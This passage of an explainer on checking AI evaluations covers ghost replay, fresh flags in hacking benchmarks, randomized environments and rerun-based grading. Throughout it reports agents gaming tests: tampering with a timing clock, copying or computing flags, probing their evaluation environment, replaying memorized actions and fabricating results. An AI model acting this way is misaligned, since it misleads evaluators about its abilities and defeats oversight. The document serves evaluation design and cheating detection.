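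Ghost replay can also fail legitimate kernels. If the second run reuses the first run's memory block, the old output may still be in it, and a legitimate kernel will seem to have done nothing. The evaluator can avoid this by overwriting the memory between runs. A similar problem occurs when a kernel's correct output is all zeros and the memory it receives already contains zeros.

Zang and colleagues combine ghost replay with the source code scan and, on NVIDIA hardware, a record of which kernels ran. These checks stopped 13 submissions when six models made one attempt at each operation and 30 when they made up to five. By a rough calculation from the published pass rates, this is about 5% of the submissions that had passed the numerical tests. All but one of the 30 involved standard PyTorch operations, which have ready-made functions that are easy to call. The published counts combine the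 three checks, so it is unclear how many cheats ghost replay would have caught by itself.

### A weak test does not prove that anyone cheated

Suppose a sorting test generates its array from one fixed seed and gives the program the same array in all five timed trials. A program could sort the array once and return the stored result in the other four trials. The test needs repair, but a submitted program that sorts the array every time has not cheated.

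Shao and colleagues build this distinction into their method for auditing agents. They ask whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the score rose as a result. All three must hold before they blame an agent's shortcut for a misleading score. They measure the effect as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. In the sorting example, the evaluator could estimate S_intended by timing the program again with a new array of the same size in each trial. If the average time stays the same apart from noise, the program gained nothing from the repeated array.

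The researchers used a model to apply these rules to 2,385 records of agents' work on 15 benchmarks. In one group of 21 records, some agents had read a hidden file but had not used it in their submissions. The model correctly did not flag those cases, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers on all 21 records. It did less well on a set of scientific questions, where it found 29 of 38 answers that agents had copied from published papers and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest answers.

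Inputs are also predictable if a program can guess the seed, even when the seed isn't fixed. In another constructed case, an agent had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and its program could see how the test used its seed. The program tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the data from the first round. It could then identify the best option in every later round. A program could exploit a guessable seed in a speed test the same way, by working out the later inputs, computing their answers during the warm-up and looking them up while the clock is running.

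### Which strategies each safeguard catches

The table assumes that the grader checks the outputs of timed runs as well as their speed.

| Strategy | New values in every run | Submission runs before the reference | Ghost replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answer | Misses a correct kernel recalled from training | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hardcoded output | Catches it, unless the stored output is correct for all inputs tested | Misses it | Catches it if the program returns the output without using its kernel |
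| Reused result | Catches a cache of earlier results | Misses the program's own cache | Catches it if the cache survives until the second run |
| Looked-up answer | Misses answers taken from the reference solution or PyTorch | Catches answers left in memory by the reference solution; misses calls to PyTorch | Catches a PyTorch call that supplies the whole output; misses one that supplies part |
| Partial heuristic | Catches it if the values include cases where the rule fails | Misses it | Usually misses it, because the kernel affects the output |
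| Grader tampering | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Test recognition | Catches a wrong shortcut triggered by the array's size, if the size stays the same | Misses it | Catches it if the shortcut bypasses the kernel |

The table has no column for the better baseline because it catches none of the seven strategies. However, it removed more of GPT-5.5's apparent speedup than the hidden tests did.

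Memorized answers pass every safeguard in the table. In a task that Shao and colleagues audited, an agent had to find an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. It submitted a published design with 60 comparisons and received full credit. The design is correct for every input, so only a transcript audit could expose the memorization.

Grader tampering needs a separate defense, because a submission that interferes with the clock, as the o3 program did, can appear arbitrarily fast. An evaluator can keep the clock in a separate process and stop it only after receiving the complete output.

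## Do fresh secrets prove that an attack was real?

A fresh secret can prove that an agent broke through some protection, if the agent could not predict the secret or read it from the evaluator's systems. But it does not prove that the agent used the weakness the evaluator wanted to test.

Challenge-response suits security evaluations because a successful attack lets the attacker do something ordinary users can't, such as read a protected file or decide what a program does next. Just before a run, the evaluator can put a random value, or flag, behind the protection and ask the agent to return it. The evaluator doesn't need a reference solution because they already know the value. A single flag is also enough to rule out guessing. A flag of 16 random hexadecimal digits has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an agent that made a million guesses would have about a one in 18 trillion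 chance of finding it. Even flags made of words are hard to guess. On Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking puzzles from past contests, every model that CAISI examined tried at least once to guess a flag by combining words and clues from the puzzle, and none succeeded.

Graders that check for an effect are easier to satisfy than those that check for a secret. In one of CAISI's benchmarks, GPT-4o satisfied the grader by flooding a server with random data. Hamin and Edelman report that successes of this kind made up at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs from that benchmark.

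An agent's own report is even weaker evidence. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of several agents that attacks test copies of web applications. On a benchmark of deliberately flawed pages, only 42% of the exploits the agents reported were real, compared with 19% for a simpler single agent.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between seven fully automatic systems. As DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament* explains, each system defended a server running the same small programs, each written for the contest with at least one weakness. The systems had to repair their own copies, keep them working and attack everyone else's, with every attack going through a referee.

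In the qualifying round, an input that crashed a program had counted as proof of a weakness. The final demanded more. Each attack was itself a program, which talked to the referee while it ran. DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* gives two ways to succeed:

- **Control:** the attack program declared which bits of two of the target's internal processor values it could set, at least 20 bits in each. The referee then chose what those bits should be, and the target had to crash with exactly those bits in place.
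- **Disclosure:** the referee filled a protected region of the target's memory with random data, and the attack program had to send some of it back.

A recording of an earlier successful attack would fail except by chance, because it would contain the old values. In the control form, 40 old bits would match 40 new ones about once in a trillion attempts. For the disclosure form, DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary* specifies a 4,096-byte region that is refilled with new values for every connection, and any four consecutive bytes from it count as a correct answer. The region contains 4,093 such groups, and there are 4.3 billion possible four-byte values, so an old answer would be right about once in a million attempts. A working attack program passes because it can act on whatever values the referee picks. As in Freivalds' check, the submitter has to commit to the work before the evaluator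 chooses at random.

The referee also had to stop defenders from protecting the secret by wiping the region or switching the program off. DARPA encouraged developers to make their programs use the random data in normal operation, for example as a list of passwords or the map of a maze, so that wiping it would break something. The referee sent each defended program a stream of ordinary requests and took away points if the answers were wrong or slow. Each program came with a generator that could produce at least a million different requests.

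A correct response to the referee did not show who had discovered the weakness. Each finalist received a record of the network traffic that reached its server. According to *CGC Wrapup Video*, a post on the Dailydave mailing list, a system could replay that traffic on its own machines, identify the attacks that had worked and reuse the weakness behind them. A rebuilt attack meets a new challenge as well as the original does. To trap systems that copied attacks, one finalist, Rubeus, added a fake weakness that worked only outside the contest's machines, and rivals attacked it.

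### What a fresh flag adds in current benchmarks

Most current benchmarks use the disclosure form. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates a unique flag for each exploit and places it in a file or a database entry. The agent passes if it submits the flag in any of five attempts. The researchers chose this method partly because different attacks have different effects, and a flag lets them test every attack the same way. Requiring the flag also prevents an agent from passing with an invented account of a successful attack.

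A unique flag doesn't prevent real shortcuts, and five attempts give an agent more chances to find one. If it finds a shortcut in 10% of attempts, it will pass at least once in five attempts about 41% of the time.

The flag in PACEbench is also a bare answer. It shows that the agent reached the secret once, but the evaluator can't run a flag again. Oke and colleagues also require a script that can be rerun. An independent checker, which runs with the application on a different machine from the agent, plants random secrets and reports only whether the submitted evidence matches. After the checker confirms that an attack worked, another agent writes the attack up as a standalone script, and the researchers rerun it against the application. The agents produced working scripts for 10 of 25 real weaknesses when they had the public description of the weakness, and for four without it. Planting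 a new secret before the rerun would make the rerun a full challenge-response test of the script.

### How many captured flags did ExploitGym's judge reject?

In *ExploitGym* (May 2026), Wang, Schiller and colleagues add a second check because they consider a captured flag "necessary but not sufficient". The benchmark has 898 tasks built from real weaknesses: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Each task gives the agent a description of one weakness and an input that triggers it. The agent has two hours to turn this into an attack that runs unauthorized code and retrieves a newly generated flag. An AI judge then reviews the agent's steps and files, and accepts the attack only if the attack relied on the given weakness, and not on a different one or on a copy of a known public exploit.

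| Model | Flags captured | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| All models | 575 | 369 | 206 |

The judging stage rejected 206 of the 575 captured flags, or 36%. If the flag had been the only test, GPT-5.5 would have seemed almost level with Mythos Preview.

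Many of the rejected attacks were real. Wang and colleagues found that agents often switched to a more useful flaw they came across near the assigned one. Less often, an agent decided that the assigned flaw would not lead to a working attack and searched the program for another. The researchers regard this as an important sign of capability, and it arguably takes more skill than the assigned task. Whether such a flag is a false pass depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone testing whether a model can break into a system should count it, but a software maintainer checking whether one particular flaw is dangerous should not, because the attack used a different flaw.

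The judge can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human verdicts on 58 attacks. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with people on all 58, and one built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. The Claude judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 attacks that had used an unrelated flaw. For most models, the researchers used both judges and sent disagreements to people, but they used only the Claude judge for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be false passes, though two errors are too few for a reliable estimate.

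### Running the attack on a repaired program

Another way to find out which weakness an attack used is to remove that weakness and repeat the attack. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao et al., 2026) does this for one of its two scores. Each of its 100 tasks gives an agent two compiled versions of a real program, from before and after a security fix, without source code or any description of the flaw. The agent has to work out what the fix repaired.

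For the first score, the agent submits an input meant to trigger the flaw. The evaluators run it on hidden copies of the old and repaired versions, which contain extra code that detects memory errors. The input must cause the expected error in the old version and none in the repaired one. Like the ghost replay test for graphics kernels, the run on the repaired version removes what the result should depend on, in this case the flaw, so a genuine submission should stop working.

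For the second score, the agent has to attack a separate server that runs the old version and retrieve a fresh flag. People then read the record of the attack and reject the flag if the agent got it by reaching into the evaluation environment or by using a feature of the program that runs commands for anyone who asks. The agents triggered the right flaw much more often than they completed an attack. GPT-5.6 triggered it in 88% of tasks and completed an attack in 20%. The figures were 85% and 6% for Claude Opus 5, and 64% and zero for Kimi K3.

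The evaluation tests the triggering input on both the old and repaired versions, but it doesn't require the attack that retrieves the flag to pass the same test. Wijayadi and colleagues describe agents that gave up on their first finding and turned to another weakness in the old version. An evaluator could catch this by running the finished attack on the repaired version with another new flag. If the attack still succeeded, it must have used a different weakness.

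The evaluator would learn less if the attack failed on the repaired version, because the median fix in this benchmark changed 1,003 lines of source code and could easily break an attack by accident or remove several weaknesses at once. DARPA could make a cleaner comparison because its programs were written for the contest. The programmers had to mark the repair for each weakness separately in the source code, so the organizers could build a version that differed only in that repair.

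An evaluator who knows the intended weakness in advance can use a check that takes less work. Oke and colleagues admit that their checker is "mechanism blind", meaning any weakness with the same effect will satisfy it. For known weaknesses, they therefore also require that the request behind the attack went to the right part of the application, had the expected form and came from a user with the right level of access.

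### A secret must be unpredictable as well as new

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in OpenAI's own ExploitGym runs in July 2026 could compute the flags from a default seed, and that OpenAI had apparently not implemented the check on how agents obtained the flags.

An agent that knows the rule and seed used to generate flags can compute a new flag without accessing the target, however long the flag is.

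The evaluator should draw each flag from a cryptographic source of randomness, or derive it from a secret key created for that run, and keep the key off every machine the agent can reach. Benchmark software that anyone can download should not start until its default seed has been changed. If several agents attempt the same task, each needs its own flag so that one can't use a flag another has found.

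### What happened when the flags were old

Cybench's original flags are fixed, and many of its puzzles have solutions on the web. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 study from the security company Dreadnode, measured how much this matters by running 22 models with web search tools on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. Each model attempted every task three times: once with no mention of cheating, once with an instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately, and once with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. This produced 1,518 records of the agents' work, called traces. The researchers excluded 23 because one model had stopped without doing anything. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked the traces for cheating, and people settled the remaining disputes.

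| Instructions | Passes | Passes with signs of cheating | Pass rate | Solved with no sign of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary warning | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe warning | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Without a warning, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two of those passes were clean.

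Kouremetis and colleagues overstate the effect of cheating when they attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to it. They counted a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for the puzzle or its contest by name, even if the search found nothing and the agent then solved the puzzle itself. The clean rate also understates what the models could do. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without a warning, eight of them cleanly. With the ordinary warning it passed 20, all of them cleanly. The researchers estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks, so 12 more clean passes are hard to attribute to chance. The agent had been looking up answers to puzzles it could solve. When a model looks up an answer, the evaluator therefore can't tell whether it has the skill.

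### Why NIST's figure is so much lower

Hamin and Edelman estimate that at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs contain successful cheating. Dreadnode's figure is 37.1%, but much of the difference arises because Dreadnode reports cheating as a share of passes, while Hamin and Edelman report it as a share of all attempts, including failures. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all its attempts, which is still about 50 times Hamin and Edelman's figure.

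The two audits also counted different things. CAISI counted a case only if the agent had succeeded by using a solution it found online, and people confirmed each case. Dreadnode counted any pass that showed signs of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a third audit, Meerkat, which required stricter evidence than theirs and found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

The models and their tools also differed. CAISI searched old logs and found only four cases where a model had succeeded this way, three from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from the other models it checked. Those agents reached the web through general programming tools. Dreadnode tested newer models and gave them a search tool, and nothing in the unwarned runs discouraged them from using it. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may include default instructions that already suppress some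 cheating. Nobody has rerun one audit under the other's conditions, so it is unknown how much of the gap each difference explains.

Figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gives every task a defined scope and a set of rules, fit the idea that rules affect how often models cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models AISI tested attempted to cheat in 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. In Dreadnode's tests, models attempted to cheat on 33.0% of tasks without a warning, 18.6% with the ordinary warning and 8.5% with the severe one. The comparison is rough because the tasks and detection methods differ.

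### Which of these cheats would a fresh flag stop?

Fresh, unpredictable flags would stop an agent from passing with:

- a flag copied from a published solution (a looked-up answer)
- a flag recalled from training, as Opus 4.7 managed for two picoCTF challenges (a memorized answer)
- a flag left in the task's files from the original contest, which CAISI found agents had discovered in one Cybench configuration file
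- a script that prints a flag captured in an earlier run (a hardcoded output)

They would not stop an agent that:

- follows a published solution step by step and captures the new flag with it
- reads the new flag from the evaluator's own files or systems
- breaks in through an easier weakness than the intended one
- reuses an attack that someone else worked out

Dreadnode's published counts don't show how many of the 78 cheated passes came from copying a flag and how many came from copying a method. Web searches were involved in 161 of the 167 unwarned attempts to cheat. Rewriting the puzzle, as Evolve-CTF does, leaves a published method usable. Cutting off web access is more effective, although a model may still remember the method.

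Replacing an old flag can also take work. Thirteen of the 23 tasks are cryptography puzzles. In many such puzzles, the agent receives the flag inside an encrypted file, so the evaluator has to encrypt a new flag and check that the puzzle is still solvable.

Probing the environment, the second cheat on the list of those that fresh flags miss, becomes more important as other ways of cheating are closed off. With the severe warning, the number of tasks on which agents searched the web for answers fell from 161 to 25, but the number on which they probed their own environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not probed their environment before started doing so.

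*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that security evaluations are especially exposed to this problem because the skill they measure is also the skill needed to break them. If the target is a carefully checked piece of software and the evaluation runs on an ordinary computer, the computer may be easier to attack than the software. The paper proposes instructing an agent to cheat, giving it a budget of, say, $10,000, and treating the environment as secure enough if the agent fails to break it within that budget.

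They also recommend planting decoy secrets, called canaries, in places where an honest solver has no reason to look. If a decoy turns up in the agent's work, the evaluator knows the agent went where it should not have and can discard the score. Decoys have to be random for the same reason that flags do. They catch only an agent that picks one up, so they miss an agent that goes straight to the real flag.

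## Can changed starting conditions expose an agent that replays a memorized sequence?

Changing the starting conditions can expose an agent that replays a memorized sequence, but only if the new conditions require different actions. An agent can also fail after the change for reasons unrelated to memorization.

A memorized sequence is a list of actions, such as "tap the third icon, type 'milk', tap Save". An agent that replays this list without looking at the screen follows an open-loop policy. An agent with a closed-loop policy chooses each action based on what it observes. If an update moves the Save button, the closed-loop agent can look for it, while the open-loop agent still taps the old spot.

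In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state always has the same result. If every run also starts in the same state, an agent that replays the actions from one successful run will succeed every time. Scores from identical reruns therefore can't distinguish it from an agent that chooses its actions based on what is on the screen.

### The Brute and sticky actions

The Arcade Learning Environment, in which AI agents play dozens of Atari 2600 games, had this weakness. The console had no source of randomness, so the same joystick movements nearly always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried in a tree, along with the points that followed. It usually repeats the best sequence so far, but occasionally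 tries a random action to find a better one. It needs to try each branch only once because the outcome never changes. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning algorithm of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy is sticky actions. At every time step, there is a 25% chance that the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. If a memorized sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late move.

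The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen. Each figure is the average score over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
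| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score on every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. The researchers trained each algorithm from scratch under sticky actions, so the results show that the Brute could not find a good sequence under those conditions. They did not test replaying a finished recording, though the 0.3% figure suggests that a long one would rarely play out as recorded.

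Sticky actions can also lower the score of an agent that isn't replaying a memorized sequence. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for training game-playing agents, reports that sticky actions usually lower these agents' scores but leave the better agent ahead.

### Random starts and unseen levels

Some evaluators varied only the beginning of the game. They made the agent wait for a random number of steps, or started it from one of several positions taken from human play. Machado and colleagues say that methods like the Brute still do well under both schemes. Nothing varies after the start, so an algorithm that can recognize 30 starts needs to memorize only 30 sequences. In Freeway, the random wait makes no difference.

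*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) argues that sticky actions are also a superficial fix, because the agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations. Its benchmark, Procgen, has 16 games with procedurally generated levels. The seed sets each level's layout, artwork and object positions, so an evaluator can test an agent on levels it has never played.

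Researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 game levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on small sets did much worse on new levels in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order. They learned to complete the first several in most games, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

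These agents responded to the screen, so they were not replaying a fixed list of actions. Sticky actions test whether such an agent can recover from a delayed action. An agent that recovers on a level it knows may still fail on an unfamiliar one, and testing it on new levels would reveal that failure.

### A recording that outscored its source

Many benchmarks for language-model agents that operate phone and computer software start each task from a fixed state. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) tested how well a recording could perform on such tasks. For each task, they saved the clicks and keystrokes from one successful attempt by a leading model. A script of about one megabyte then repeated them without any input from the screen.

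| Benchmark | Source model | Success rate of the model | Success rate of the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone, 96 of 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

A recording can score higher than the model that produced it because it keeps only the successful attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaged over tasks, this is called pass@k. In a deterministic environment, replaying a successful attempt always succeeds, so the recording's expected score equals the model's pass@k. If the model solves a task 30% of the time, ten attempts will produce a usable recording about 97% of the time.

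D'Oro and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence. That goes further than their experiment supports, because the models had to find the sequences before anyone could record them. The experiment does show that these two benchmarks would give full credit for a memorized sequence.

Their own benchmark, DigiWorld, has 15 purpose-built Android apps. It varies the task details, the app's data, the visual theme and the starting screen, giving more than 3.2 million configurations. The recording still passed simple tasks such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place, but it failed almost completely on tasks that depended on the data, such as searching or filtering.

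The recording repeated its keystrokes exactly. A better script could leave blanks for the recipient and the amount, and might then still work when those details changed, as long as the buttons did not move. Such scripts also have legitimate uses. *EchoPath* (2026) presents a system that stores a successful procedure, adapts it to the new case and replays it to avoid working everything out again. Replay is a problem in an evaluation when the score is supposed to measure whether the agent can work out the steps itself.

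### Filling in a template at random

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 task templates across 20 real Android apps. In one, the agent must send a given text message to a given phone number. Before each run, the software uses a random seed to fill in the template's details and sets up the phone to match. Afterwards, the grader checks the phone's message database for that text and number. The agent can pass by any sequence of actions that produces the correct state, but replaying a recorded run fails because it sends an old message to an old number.

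A new seed can also make a task easier or harder. The researchers' agent, built on GPT-4 Turbo, scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% on three seeds. They then ran selected tasks 20 times with one seed and 20 times with different seeds. With the single seed, the agent seemed unable to add an expense or edit a note, but with varied seeds it did both fairly often. Their main results still all use seed 30, so a submitter who prepared recordings for that seed would face no variation.

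Random parameters also leave the app looking the same. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead changed the appearance and content of six simple apps, for example by switching to a dark theme, an ornate font or German text. Seven agents attempted 15 easy tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. The average success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 63% to 4% depending on the version of the apps. Such a drop may only reflect brittleness, so it is weak evidence that an agent is replaying a memorized sequence.

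Every generated instance must also be solvable and require the agent to act. DigiWorld's software checks, for example, that an account holds enough money for the requested transfer. It also removes configurations in which the task is already complete, because an agent could pass those by doing nothing. Even fixed tasks can be impossible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) describes an OSWorld task that asks for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

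Two benchmarks from 2026 generate each instance from a template and a seed. In *AgentLTL*, which tests whether agents follow a set procedure, the generator carries out the procedure itself to compute the expected answer. Many seeds don't guarantee much variety. For example, one *AgentLTL* parameter has only ten possible values because it depends only on the seed's last digit.

*ContractBench* (2026) uses ten fixed seeds for each of 33 tasks, and its reference solutions pass all 330 instances. Fixed seeds let other researchers repeat the test exactly, but a submitter could memorize all 330 instances. Using new seeds for each evaluation and publishing them only afterwards would prevent this.

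*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) withholds entire games. Agents receive no instructions and must work out the rules by playing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page lists 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private environments. The public games deliberately leave out some mechanics from the private set. This omission matters because agents have nearly reached the maximum score on the public games, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). The researchers hid the games' names from the models, but warn that a model could still recognize a game from how it looks or behaves.

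### A failed replay is not proof of cheating

An evaluator who changes the data needs to run the agent again to see whether it can adapt. Replaying the agent's recorded actions might save money, but the test would be unfair. An honest agent chose its actions for the old data, so its recording may fail just as a cheat's would.

Even a replay under the original conditions can fail to match the original record. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, started with 147 recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. They took the 71 runs in which the agent had failed its task and replayed the code from each one twice under each of two treatments, for a total of 284 attempts. The first treatment set the random seed once, and the second also reset the random number generator to that seed before every step. The table shows,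 for each treatment, how many of the 71 runs matched the original record both times.

| What had to match | Seed set once | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

The remaining run was too slow to finish, so its final result is unknown. With the seed set once, 29 runs failed the strictest comparison. In 25 of them, the first difference was in text about when a login token would expire. The other four printed the same output but left different data in the phone app, including different password-reset codes.

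The code was the same every time and the differences came from random values, so none of this is evidence of cheating. Of the 30 runs with two or more login requests, only one matched under the first treatment and 27 matched under the second. The other 41 runs all matched under both. An evaluator who treated every mismatch as suspicious would have flagged agents for logging in more than once.

Resetting the generator creates a different problem, because it can give every login the same token. In one run, 20 logins produced 20 different tokens under the first treatment but the same token every time under the second, yet both replays had matched the record on every check. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out of the latest session and tried to use the first token. The token worked under the first treatment but failed under the second, because the logout had cancelled the only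 token.

The replay evaluator therefore has to decide which differences matter. Comparing only the verdict ignores harmless changes in text but can also miss a difference that affects a later step. The study used one old agent and replayed only its failures, so it cannot show how often a genuine pass would still pass when replayed.

### A recording can look perfectly reliable

Repeating a task measures how consistently an agent succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. By contrast, pass@k requires only one success. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimates for that task are

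pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three successes in four attempts, pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%, and pass@2 is 100%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formulas assume earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

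Newer models show the same gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 solved the largest share on all 20 attempts, at 47.53%.

These figures measure reliability under the conditions the evaluator repeats. If nothing changes between attempts, a recording that works once works every time, so its pass^k equals its single-attempt score for any k. If Kimi-K3's business tasks were fully deterministic, recordings of its successes would have a pass^20 of 93.89%, more than five times the model's own figure and almost twice that of Claude Opus 5.

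τ-bench does vary the conversation, because a language model plays the customer and words its messages differently each time. But the customer's instructions and the starting database stay the same, and the grader checks only the final database and whether the agent's replies contain the required information. An agent that recognized the customer could make the stored database change, state the stored figures and pass every time, whatever the customer said.

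The evaluator can make pass^k sensitive to memorization by drawing a new instance for each attempt. However, even an agent that doesn't rely on memorization will fail more often on the harder instances, so the result will reflect both the agent's inconsistency and differences in difficulty. Running each of several instances several times helps to separate the two. Rawles and colleagues ran one of their instances repeatedly in this way.

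### Which strategies new seeds and states catch

| Strategy | Caught if | Missed if |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized answer | The recalled steps or answer fit only the old instance | The model recalls a method that works on every instance, or the evaluator reuses a known seed |
| Hardcoded output | The new instance needs different actions or a different final state | The same taps still work, as with logging out |
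| Reused result | The reset deletes the stored result, or new data make it wrong | The result survives the reset and is still correct |
| Looked-up answer | The agent finds the answer to an old instance | The agent can read the new expected answer, or run the generator with the new seed |
| Partial heuristic | The changes include a case where the rule fails | Only the names and amounts change, and the rule does not depend on them |
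| Grader tampering | The tampering relies on a detail that the evaluator has changed | The tampering works on any instance |
| Test recognition | The agent relies on a cue that the evaluator has changed | Other cues remain, such as AndroidWorld's clock, which always starts at 15:34 on October 15, 2023 |

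## Can research results and competition entries be checked by running them again?

Running research code again can show that it produces the reported result, but not that the method is sound. It also does not detect competition entries that have the answers stored in them.

An AI agent can submit a table of results without ever running the experiment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, uses the term "result fabrication" for reporting a figure that no run produced, whether invented or copied from the paper the agent had to reproduce. A file of predictions can be faked too, because anyone who has the answers can type them in. Some evaluators therefore also require the code and run it on a clean machine. To fake a result then, the agent has to put the fake in the code, where a reader can find it.

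### How PaperBench grades a replication

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, tested whether agents could replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without the original code. The benchmark, which OpenAI released in April 2025, works as follows:

1. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It may browse the web, but it may not use the authors' code or any other known replication.
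2. It writes its own code, including a script called reproduce.sh that runs all the experiments.
3. The evaluator copies the submission to a fresh machine with a graphics processor and runs the script there.
4. A judge model marks the work against pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in total, which the papers' authors helped to write. The score is the weighted share that the submission meets.

Some requirements cover whether the code looks correct, some whether the script ran a given experiment, and some whether the results agree with the paper. For the results, the judge looks at the script, its log and the files that the rerun created or changed, so a results file that the agent saved earlier doesn't count.

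| | Code written | Experiments executed | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, 12 hours | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Human researchers, best of three attempts (three papers only) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

These models are long out of date, but the table shows how much an evaluator can miss by only reading code. o1's code met 43% of the code requirements but reproduced none of the results. On a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades the code without rerunning it, o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full version.

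The gap is not evidence of cheating. Most of the models often stopped early and had trouble getting their code to run as a whole. The average script finished in 5.5 minutes, although the evaluator allowed 12 hours. Even the human researchers, who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning, matched only 9% of the results.

An agent could still fake its results in PaperBench. It has the paper, so it knows which numbers to aim for. Its script could call a program that writes those numbers to a new file, and the rerun would create that file as a real experiment would. The judge does not see the source code when it grades results. It sees the code when it grades the other requirements, but it is less reliable there. Measured against human graders, the judge's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 on results and 0.72 on code. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot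 rule out loopholes.

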